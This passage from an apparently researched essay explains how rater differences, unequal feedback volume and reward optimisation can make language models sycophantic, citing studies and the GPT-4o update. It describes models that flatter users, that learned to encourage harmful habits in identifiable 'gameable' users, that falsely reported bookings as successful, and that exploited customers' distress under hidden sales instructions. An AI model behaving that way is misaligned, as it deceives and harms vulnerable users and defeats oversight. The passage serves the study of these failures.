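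The effect of differences between raters also depends on the scale used to compare pools. If two pools have the same average choice rate, differences have no effect on a single pair of responses, as with the earlier uniform and varied pools that both chose agreement 60 per cent of the time. Differences weaken the tilt towards agreement only when the pools being compared have the same average log-odds, which is the natural comparison if log-odds measure how strongly people feel.

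Modest differences have little effect on either scale. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) approximates the pooled choice share from the average and variance of raters' preferences. For a small average m and a modest variance V, the approximation implies a reward gap of about m × (1 − V/4). If half the raters were at 0.7 and half at −0.3, the variance would be 0.25 and the gap would fall only from 0.20 to 0.19. The second pool in the table has a variance of 4, which is too large for the approximation, but it shows how far apart raters must be before the gap shrinks by more than half.

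Medical statisticians call this shrinkage noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* describes an imaginary trial in which a treatment multiplies every patient's odds of some outcome by ten, but patients' starting odds differ enormously. The odds ratio between the treated and untreated groups as wholes is only about 1.6. The trial isn't flawed, and a larger sample wouldn't change the ratio.

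The same thing would happen if raters were equally susceptible but disagreed about something else, such as how long an answer should be. Suppose the agreeing answer is also the longer one, and that half the raters love long answers and half hate them. Their different tastes in length would spread out their log-odds and shrink the reward gap. A small gap could therefore understate the raters' shared taste for agreement if they disagree about many other things.

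### Pooling as a Borda count

Real datasets contain many possible answers to a prompt, so the reward model has to fit more than one pair. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity and passing mood are both examples. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count.

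The Borda count is a voting rule, and an answer's Borda count here is its average chance of beating the other candidate answers when a random rater chooses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the reward must rank answers by Borda count. When the rewards fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted win rate, so the answer with the higher actual win rate must have the higher reward.

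With only two candidates, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the reward gap in the table changed sign as soon as the agreeing answer's share fell below half. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Poorer students need the information badly, but training on the pooled reward makes the chatbot mention it less.

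In that example the rule ignores a minority with a strong and reasonable need. It would also ignore a minority with an intense appetite for flattery, which would be welcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the pooled reward ranks answers by their average value to raters if individual raters' differences from that average follow the same random distribution for every answer. Differences in susceptibility to flattery probably don't meet this condition, because they affect how much raters value answers that agree with them far more than how much they value corrections.

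A further result of the Borda count is that the candidates a developer happens to include can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an evasive caption, which neither repeats the false claim nor corrects it, joins the two captions in the third pool. Each rater gives the answers these personal scores:

| Answer | Susceptible raters (20%) | Other raters (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 3 | 0 |
| Evades | 1 | −4 |
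| Corrects | 0 | 0.5 |

Nobody's preference between agreement and correction has changed, and the agreeing answer still wins only 49.3 per cent of comparisons between the two. But the agreeing answer beats the evasive one 96 per cent of the time, while the correction does so only 85 per cent of the time. If the three pairs appear equally often, the pooled reward puts the agreeing answer 0.17 points above the correction, up from 0.03 points below. The majority dislikes the evasive answer so strongly that its comparisons with that answer hardly distinguish between agreement and correction, so the susceptible minority's comparisons largely determine which of the two ranks higher.

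Only one of these three comparisons is a mixed pair. The rule that only mixed pairs can create a reward gap holds exactly when a single set of scores can reproduce all the choice shares. Shirali and colleagues prove that this can fail when raters differ, even if each rater follows Bradley-Terry perfectly. In 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, they found that changing how often each option appeared as a candidate could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases and the top choice in 136. Those questions weren't about flattery, but they show that this sensitivity arises with real differences of opinion.

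### What a pooled dataset cannot reveal

A gap of 0.08 could come from raters who all slightly prefer agreement or from two groups with strong, opposite preferences. No one can tell which from anonymous labels, however many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover even the order of the raters' average preferences from anonymous comparisons. The near-zero preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Community Alignment is ambiguous in the same way, but that dataset identifies its raters, so someone could check which explanation is right.

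*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a pooled reward reflects a rule for combining people's choices, and that this rule depends on how developers sample the comparisons and fit the scores. The reward is therefore not a neutral measurement of what people want. Direct Preference Optimization has no separate reward model, but it combines conflicting choices by the same rule.

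How much this matters to users depends on how far the pooled ranking departs from the average preference. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes the worst-case ratio between the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve and the trained policy's average satisfaction. For RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization, this ratio is at least roughly proportional to how sharply raters' choices follow their preferences, even without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with that sharpness or have no limit, depending on how developers sample the pairs that raters compare.

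Pooling may do much less harm in ordinary cases. Shirali and colleagues relabelled the HH-RLHF dataset with three imaginary types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on the pooled labels ranked 89.6 per cent of test pairs in the same order as the average preference of the three types. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on, which should recover the average, raised the figure to 93.9 per cent. Pooling therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points in this experiment, and the rest of the error must have other causes, such as limited data.

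### From a reward gap to a more sycophantic model

A gap of 0.20 looks small, but optimisation can magnify it. Shapira and colleagues analysed how much. Let k be the strength of optimisation, which is 1/β in the formula for the ideal policy. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For any prompt, they prove that

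change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(k × reward)) / average of e^(k × reward)

Here A is 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false claim and 0 for one that doesn't, and both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive, and agreement therefore becomes more common, exactly when agreeing answers have larger multipliers on average than the other answers.

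Suppose the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time, k is 5, and the reward is 0.20 for agreement and 0 for correction. The multipliers are then e^1, or 2.72, for agreement and 1 for correction. Their average is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.52, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.36. Dividing the covariance by the average gives an increase of about 24 percentage points, so the trained model agrees 54 per cent of the time.

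The next table does this for all four pools, with weaker and stronger optimisation for comparison. It assumes that the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees.

| Pool of raters | Reward gap | Agreement at k = 1 | At k = 5 | At k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.2 | 0.20 | 34% | 54% | 96% |
| Half at 2.2, half at −1.8 | 0.08 | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| 20% at 3, 80% at −0.5 | −0.03 | 29% | 27% | 19% |
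| 80% at 0.5, 20% at −3 | 0.03 | 31% | 33% | 44% |

With moderate optimisation, a model trained on raters who all mildly prefer agreement agrees with false claims twice as often as one trained on raters with the same average preference but a very susceptible minority. The second model agrees no more often than it did before training. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because the true spread of raters' log-odds is unknown and real rewards depend on much more than agreement.

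When optimisation is weak, only the average scores matter, so the sign of the reward gap determines whether agreement with false claims rises or falls. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition.

Strong optimisation can break the condition, because a few answers with exceptional scores come to dominate. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, unusually well written, scores 3. Agreement then scores 0.7 higher on average. Starting from 30 per cent, agreement rises to 34 per cent when k is 0.5 but falls to 7 per cent when k is 2, because the policy then produces mostly the excellent corrections. Rare but very high-scoring flattery could have the opposite effect, making a model sycophantic even though corrections score higher on average.

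### How the gap depends on raters' choices

Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic to connect the reward gap with human judgments. For each mixed pair, they convert the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer to log-odds. They then average these log-odds over all the mixed pairs for a prompt, weighting each pair by how likely the starting model is to write its answers. If a single set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce every choice share, this statistic equals the reward gap.

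The calculation first averages raters' probabilities for each pair, which limits the influence of any one extreme rater. It then averages log-odds across pairs, and because log-odds are unbounded, one extreme answer can greatly change the result. Suppose 80 per cent of the agreeing answers beat the corrections 65 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent, perhaps because they are too obsequious, win only 5 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers win 53 per cent of all contests, yet their average score is 0.09 points below that of the corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreeing answers win nearly all the time, provided that their rare losses are large enough in log-odds.

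How often raters choose agreement is therefore not quite enough to predict whether training will make a model more or less sycophantic. Training on a dataset in which agreement usually wins could still make a model correct people more, if raters penalise the worst flattery severely. This would only hold for weak optimisation, since a more strongly optimised model would learn to avoid the grovelling answers and keep the agreeable ones that score well.

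### Testing public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then checked whether real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions from SycophancyEval, Sharma and colleagues' set of prompts in which a user tentatively suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, Shapira's team generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under one to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers.

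Answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than answers that corrected them on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest, and it was slightly higher when users challenged an answer than when they suggested one. Although the reward favoured correction on most prompts, a policy still has plenty of opportunity to learn agreement from the rest.

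The two instructions may also have produced different styles, since an answer written to support the user could be more encouraging or less hedged. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have rewarded the style more than the agreement, and they didn't control for length or the intensity of the sentiment. Their prompts also include a template in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their examples asks for the model's favourite colour. A positive gap on such prompts isn't evidence of sycophancy, but it may count towards the total.

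To test whether the reward gap predicts behaviour, they used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. A larger N selects more strongly for high reward without further training. They divided the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, as measured on another model's answers. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one, as the theory predicts.

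This is good evidence that the reward affects behaviour, but weaker evidence about the raters. The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the test would have come out this way even if the gap had come from a quirk of that model. Nobody can trace the scores to particular raters either, so a positive gap doesn't show how many of them preferred agreement.

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores. If the reward depended only on agreement and the starting model agreed 30 per cent of the time, choosing the best of four answers would give 76 per cent agreement for any positive gap, whether 0.20 or 0.03, and less than 1 per cent for any negative gap. Symmetric differences between raters would therefore have no effect, because they shrink the gap but keep its sign. A lopsided pool of raters that reversed the sign would cut agreement from 76 per cent to less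 than 1 per cent. In practice, answers differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so the size of the gap does matter, though the sign is still more important than it is in gentle training.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a supervised model was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before it. This is a little surprising if most prompts have a gap that favours correction. The positive gaps may have been larger than the negative ones, or a few high-scoring answers may have dominated. The model may also have been trained on a reward with a stronger tilt than the three tested.

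### When the assumptions fail

The pooling calculation gives every rater equal weight, which is wrong if susceptible people supply more of the labels. It also assumes that each choice enters the data separately, but many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland voting rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

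Majority voting exaggerates small preferences. If five random raters from the first pool judge each pair, the majority favours agreement 59 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a single rater, and the reward gap rises from 0.20 to 0.38. The gap rises from 0.08 to 0.16 for the evenly divided pool and goes from −0.03 to −0.06 for the pool with a susceptible fifth. Each gap roughly doubles, so the relative effect of differences between raters stays the same, but a developer who uses majority labels loses much of the evidence that raters were closely divided.

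A real reward model may not reflect how closely raters were split, even when it is trained on every label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several annotators for each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. Reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on the disputed pairs as on those where annotators agreed. Training on all the labels instead of the majority's made the models favour answers less strongly overall but didn't solve the problem.

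This result weakens the claim that symmetric differences shrink the reward gap. The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the exact share of raters who chose each answer, but a real model has to estimate that share for answers it hasn't seen. However, the researchers measured how strongly the models favoured whichever answer they scored higher, so errors in either direction would make the models look decisive. Those errors might largely cancel out in the average gap between agreeing and correcting answers. Most of the disagreements were also about things like length, formatting and ambiguous requests, so the result may not apply to sycophancy.

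The theory also assumes that the reward model can give any answer any score, but a real model computes all its scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this restriction, the fitted reward can rank two answers in the opposite order to every rater's preference. This can happen in a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, because the weights have to suit many other comparisons at once. So even if the raters were all alike and none were susceptible to flattery, the reward could favour a sycophantic answer over a correction they all preferred, for example if agreement usually accompanied features that they liked in other comparisons.

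Shapira and colleagues offer a guarantee when the scores fit imperfectly, but only if the tilt is fairly large. Suppose that between 10 and 90 per cent of raters choose the agreeing answer in every mixed pair, that the reward model's predictions stay within the same range, and that they are wrong by two percentage points on average. The reward gap could then be as much as 0.22 below the mixed-pair bias statistic, so a tilt of 0.20, like the first pool's, would be too small to guarantee that the reward favours agreement. In one of their constructed examples, with four answers, the statistic is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07.

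## When susceptible users give more of the feedback

A few susceptible people can influence a model disproportionately if they give more of the feedback or if the model can distinguish them from other users. The calculations so far excluded both possibilities by assuming that every rater made the same number of choices and that the trained model responded to every user in the same way. Neither assumption fits a chatbot that learns from its own users, because people choose how often to click on thumbs and hearts, and their messages reveal a good deal about them.

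### How unequal volume changes the reward

In the pool described earlier, a fifth of raters strongly prefer agreement (log-odds of 3) and the rest lean towards correction (log-odds of −0.5). When all raters label equally often, the pooled reward slightly favours correction. The table shows how that changes as the susceptible fifth supply more of the labels. As before, the starting model agrees with false claims 30 per cent of the time, and k, the strength of optimisation, is 5.

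| Labels from the susceptible fifth | Labels per susceptible rater, relative to the others | Choices for the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Equal | 49.3% | −0.03 | 27% |
| 30% | 1.7 times | 55.0% | 0.20 | 54% |
| 40% | 2.7 times | 60.8% | 0.44 | 79% |
| 60% | 6 times | 72.3% | 0.96 | 98% |

No rater's preferences change from row to row. This pool is so close to balanced that 8 per cent more labels from each susceptible rater would tip the reward towards agreement. If only 2 per cent of raters were susceptible, each would need to label about 13 times as often as the other raters to have the same effect.

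The general rule is

share of choices for agreement = average of p + Cov(v, p)

where p is a rater's probability of choosing the agreeing answer and v is the number of labels they give, divided by the average number. In the 40 per cent row, the average of p is 0.493 and the covariance is 0.115, which add up to 0.608. If everyone were equally susceptible, the covariance would be zero however unevenly they labelled. So here, unlike in simple pooling, differences between people can make a model more sycophantic than their average preference would. They can also make it less so. If flattered users are too contented to click and irritated ones do most of the rating, the covariance is negative.

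A rater's generosity can also distort thumbs and hearts, because each one rates a single answer. It has no effect on a comparison between two answers. Suppose cheerful users give a thumbs-up to 90 per cent of answers and demanding users to 60 per cent, and neither group cares whether an answer agrees with them. The cheerful users mostly discuss personal matters, where 60 per cent of answers agree with the user, and the demanding users mostly ask about code, where 20 per cent do. If both groups rate equally many answers, agreeing answers get a thumbs-up 82.5 per cent of the time and other answers 70 per cent. A reward model that didn't account for the topic would learn to favour agreement.

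### Who clicks the buttons

Few people rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, in about 120 conversations. Even if each of those conversations came from a different user, about two-thirds of the users never rated an answer.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a model on the heart reactions that people can add to replies from its chatbot, Meta AI. Hearts are rarer still, with about 0.1 per cent of replies receiving one. They cluster in conversations where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and they often mark a warm goodbye.

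The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, after raising the share of replies with hearts to 10 per cent. A reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so the data also included people who never give hearts. But these people give no heart whether a reply agrees with them or corrects them, so any preference between the two must come from people who do give hearts.

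Meta then tested three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million user prompts. The version that gave most weight to the heart reward received 28 per cent more hearts than the version that ignored it, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. At the usual rate, that is only about 280 extra hearts per million replies, but the model's manner changed for everybody. It became more cheerful and scored 16 per cent lower on helpfulness. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8 per cent of replies instead of 0.7 per cent, sometimes ending conversations for no reason.

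Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the model agreed with more false claims. Their figures also describe messages and kinds of conversation rather than individual users, so they don't show whether the hearts came from a broad range of users or a few devoted ones.

The largest set of published figures on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8 per cent had a thumbs-up. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. Users gave all three kinds a thumbs-up more often than they did overall. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism in the conversations that might distort beliefs.

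These figures can't separate a person's taste from their circumstances. Someone who wants a theory confirmed may be easy to please in general, and we don't know how they would have rated a more sceptical answer. People can also only mark down a harm they have noticed, and ratings were higher than usual when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but much lower when they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it.

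The mix of people giving feedback may also be changing. Signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis or isolation, became more common in the rated conversations, and by November 2025 about 4 per cent of them showed moderate vulnerability. Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest that users may have become more willing to confide, or that more of the people giving feedback were vulnerable. As models improve at routine work, fewer people have failures to complain about, so personal conversations could make up more of the ratings even if nobody's habits changed. However, vulnerable people are not necessarily susceptible to flattery, and a person in crisis may be impatient with it.

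*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined users' written replies to chatbots in two public datasets. Negative feedback was common in later messages and positive feedback was rare, the reverse of the pattern in thumbs ratings of Claude. A developer who learned from written complaints would therefore get feedback from different moments, and perhaps different people, than one who counted thumbs.

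No published dataset seems to link how often people rate a chatbot with how susceptible they are to flattery, so it is unknown whether more susceptible users rate more or less often.

### Who keeps coming back

Susceptible users can also come to give a larger share of the feedback if they are less likely to leave. Suppose that they start as a fifth of a chatbot's users, and that 10 per cent of them leave each month, compared with 30 per cent of the others. After three months they make up 35 per cent of the remaining users, and the reward gap rises from −0.03 to 0.31, even if everyone who stays rates equally often.

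Meta's figures are consistent with part of this account. New users whose share of replies given hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in their second week. A similar increase in the share given a thumbs-down went with 7 per cent lower odds. Contented users therefore supply more of the later ratings, but these figures are correlations, and the contentment may have nothing to do with flattery.

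Evidence from experiments gives less cause for concern. Frequent AI users in the study by Conlon and Schwardmann were no more susceptible than others, and may have been less so. Before each decision, participants also said how much they wanted a chatbot's help, and they did not seem to want it more for the decisions where it did less to counter their initial leaning. But these were paid tasks in a single study, and they can't show who would still be using a chatbot months later.

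A few people use chatbots far more than most. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes users who exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. At Meta's average rate of one heart per 1,000 replies, a user who received 10,000 replies would give ten hearts, while one who received 100 would have roughly a one in ten chance of giving any. In the paper's logs, conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also lasted longer after the chatbot attributed grand significance to something. The participants were people whose chatbot use had gone badly wrong, so we can infer little from them about how common such users are. Longer conversations may also lead to those messages rather than result from them.

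### When a model can recognise who likes flattery

In the example so far, the susceptible minority have made the model agree more with everybody. A model that can recognise susceptible users can treat them differently from other users. The table extends the example to users who rate answers to their own messages, with the same starting model and strength of optimisation.

| What the model can tell | Agreement with susceptible users | Agreement with other users | Average over all users |
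|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and everyone rates equally often | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Nothing, and the susceptible fifth give 40% of ratings | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Exactly who is susceptible | Over 99% | 3% | 23% |

Recognition protects most users from the minority's preferences and makes the average slightly lower than in the first row. A developer who checked only the average would think the model had improved, even though it now agreed with nearly every false claim from a fifth of its users. The minority also doesn't have to be large or active for this to happen, as long as it gives enough ratings for the model to learn the pattern.

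Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the first demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then updated the model using a method that doesn't need paired answers.

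The main test of targeting used simulated therapy conversations. Users described a problem such as smoking, gambling or theft, and the chatbot could see notes about their character. The researchers instructed the simulation to make some users "gameable", meaning that they could give harmful encouragement a good rating. The notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The independent users rewarded sensible advice.

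Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while advising the great majority properly. By the earlier calculation, a group that small could hardly have shifted a reward that did not depend on who the user was.

In follow-up experiments, Williams and colleagues made half the users gameable and changed the clues that could identify them.

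| Clue to who was gameable | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear differences in users' messages, with no notes | The model learned harmful behaviour faster than with the notes on gullibility |
| Subtle differences in users' messages, with no notes | It struggled with one exchange but succeeded with two |
| None at the start, so only the conversation could reveal it | 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and 20% with the others |
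| Favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others | It learned harmful behaviour faster than with the notes on gullibility |

The favourite-colour result shows that the model needed only a detail that correlated with the ratings, not an understanding of gullibility. The researchers suspect that explicitly describing a user as gullible slowed learning because it made the model more careful at first. When the clues about users were poor, the model also behaved harmfully towards users who had never rewarded such behaviour.

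Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The model trained with a user group that was 2 per cent gameable scored no worse than the original on Sharma, Tong and colleagues' sycophancy tests or on a test for toxic language. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more, but the trained model could also learn subtler tactics. In a separate test where a booking tool always failed, the model trained with this filtering stopped falsely telling users that their booking had succeeded and instead talked them out of booking.

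This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but weak evidence about how often it does. The researchers built both the difference between users and the clues to it into the simulation, and a gullible user simulated by a model may be easier to detect than a real one. The behaviour was also more extreme than most sycophancy. Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation's exact realism matters less if a few real users would reward harmful answers. That seems plausible, but the model must also be able to identify those users.

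Targeting susceptible people is much harder when paid annotators judge answers to strangers' messages, because nothing in the conversation identifies the annotator. The model can then learn only what works on annotators on average. But annotators who write their own prompts, as many did for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, leave clues about themselves.

### Tests closer to real users

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with real people. Williams and colleagues considered it too expensive and ethically doubtful, because it would mean deploying increasingly harmful versions of a chatbot to collect the ratings. Later studies have tested parts of the mechanism separately.

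One part is the ability to exploit what a user reveals. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models scripted messages from customers choosing between two options. Each model received a hidden instruction from a business to push the option it would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen pushed it, and 12 used a customer's distress or money worries as an argument. Across the nine open models, such exploitation was 6.7 percentage points more common when customers mentioned distress than when they said they felt calm, and 10.4 points more common when they were short of money than when they had plenty.

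But customers who admitted knowing little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know a lot, and having nobody to talk to made no difference. The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly ever followed the hidden instruction. The experiment shows that many models can exploit a customer's weakness when told to sell something. It didn't train models on feedback, so whether ratings would teach them to do this unprompted remains open.

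It also matters whether people reward the behaviour. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which real people took advice from GPT-4o advisers that had a hidden aim. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the advisers as helpful. Training on such ratings would not teach a model to stop manipulating people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports further experiments on people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. It measures how models manipulate people and how well they succeed, but not what models learn from people's feedback.

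Raw ratings may also lose much of their influence before a model is finished. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out answers that distort a user's judgment, and used one of Anthropic's own reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Stronger selection didn't make such answers much more or less common. That reward model was meant to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so its scores may not match the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. It also didn't reliably penalise the answers that those users liked.

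### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback contributing to sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

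OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also mentions that OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. OpenAI's second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, adds that the update had introduced a separate reward based on those ratings, alongside changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

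This could happen even if every user had the same mild liking for agreement. Suppose the main reward has a gap of −0.3, favouring correction, and the thumbs ratings have a gap of 0.5, favouring agreement. If the thumbs ratings get 20 per cent of the weight, the combined gap is −0.14 and the model still learns to correct people. At 40 per cent, the gap is 0.02 and the model starts to learn agreement.

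Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour went well. So did a trial with a small number of users, which tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the model. But a trial that relies on users' approval will rarely catch a fault that users approve of, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

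Neither account shows that differences between users caused the problem. OpenAI doesn't report how many people gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, how many ratings each person gave, or whether particular users preferred the sycophantic answers. In the first account, OpenAI says that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, but gives this as a reason to offer more choice, not as an explanation of what went wrong. Everything OpenAI describes could have happened because users on average liked agreeable answers in the short term, or because a smaller group gave far more ratings than others. Only ratings broken down by user could distinguish between these explanations.

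Targeting like that in Williams's simulation seems a less likely explanation. The change was obvious to OpenAI within days, whereas a model that flattered only a small, recognisable group would have looked normal to most people. Memory could help a model recognise such a group. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes many users who believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep people using it. The two accounts don't support this, but they do show that approval from users outweighed the testers' doubts.

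### What developers have changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when users in a trial liked the model. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. That could help with answers people come to regret, but it would help less when people go on believing something false. If OpenAI measured satisfaction only among people who stayed, it would also miss anyone the flattery had driven away. Neither account proposes limiting how much any one user's ratings count.

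Meta kept its heart reward but concluded that a smaller weight gave a better balance. That version still earned 9.7 per cent more hearts, with a much smaller loss of helpfulness and no obvious overuse of goodbyes. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only when a separate reward model, trained on annotators' choices, rates the answer as helpful. This would stop the model from being rewarded for some tricks that win hearts, but not for flattery that the annotators also like.

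Chatbots in general don't seem to be getting more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time. However, their messages differed only in the decision and which way the user was leaning, so the test could have missed a model that flattered only users it recognised as susceptible.

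## How much sycophancy comes from preference training

The last step in the hypothesis is that optimisation turns a reward for agreement into sycophantic behaviour. If models were just as sycophantic before preference training as after it, differences between raters would seem to explain little. Researchers can check this with open models whose developers publish checkpoints, the saved copies of a model from each stage of training. Preference training adds little sycophancy to these models on average, but machines made most or all of the choices the models learned from.

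### Scores at each stage

Yang and colleagues ran three sets of tests on three families of small open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct mathematical or medical answer for a wrong one when the user disputes it. An opinion test from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) describes a user and their views, then measures how often the model agrees with the user, so a neutral model would score 50 per cent. ELEPHANT covers personal advice, including how often a model validates the user or accepts a doubtful premise.

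The table gives sycophancy scores in per cent. "Example answers" refers to fine-tuning, the stage before preference training.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
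| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the sycophancy score after training on example answers was at least 92 per cent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, sycophancy rose by an average of only 0.3 points.

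Training on example answers had a much larger effect on personal advice. OLMo 3 validated the user in 26 per cent of its answers to open-ended requests after pretraining and in 84 per cent after this stage. People answering the same requests did so 19 per cent of the time. Some of the increase is an artefact, because pretrained models often produce incoherent text. Among OLMo 3's coherent answers, the rate after pretraining was 47 per cent.

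OLMo 3's biggest increase on the opinion test, from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent, came after preference training, during a final stage of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This method is designed for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so it isn't obvious why it should make a model side with users on politics and philosophy.

### What a small average change can hide

Preference training mattered more for Tülu 3's opinions than it appears from the 92 per cent figure. It raised that score from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent, which doubled the odds of siding with the user. The same change in log-odds would take a neutral model from 50 to 67 per cent.

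The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. On SycEval, preference training made OLMo 3 abandon more correct answers in mathematics (from 47 to 54 per cent) but fewer in medicine (from 87 to 82 per cent). ELEPHANT includes posts by people whom Reddit users judged to be in the wrong. After preference training, OLMo 3 validated these people more often (from 74 to 88 per cent) but accepted their framing of events less often (from 88 to 71 per cent).

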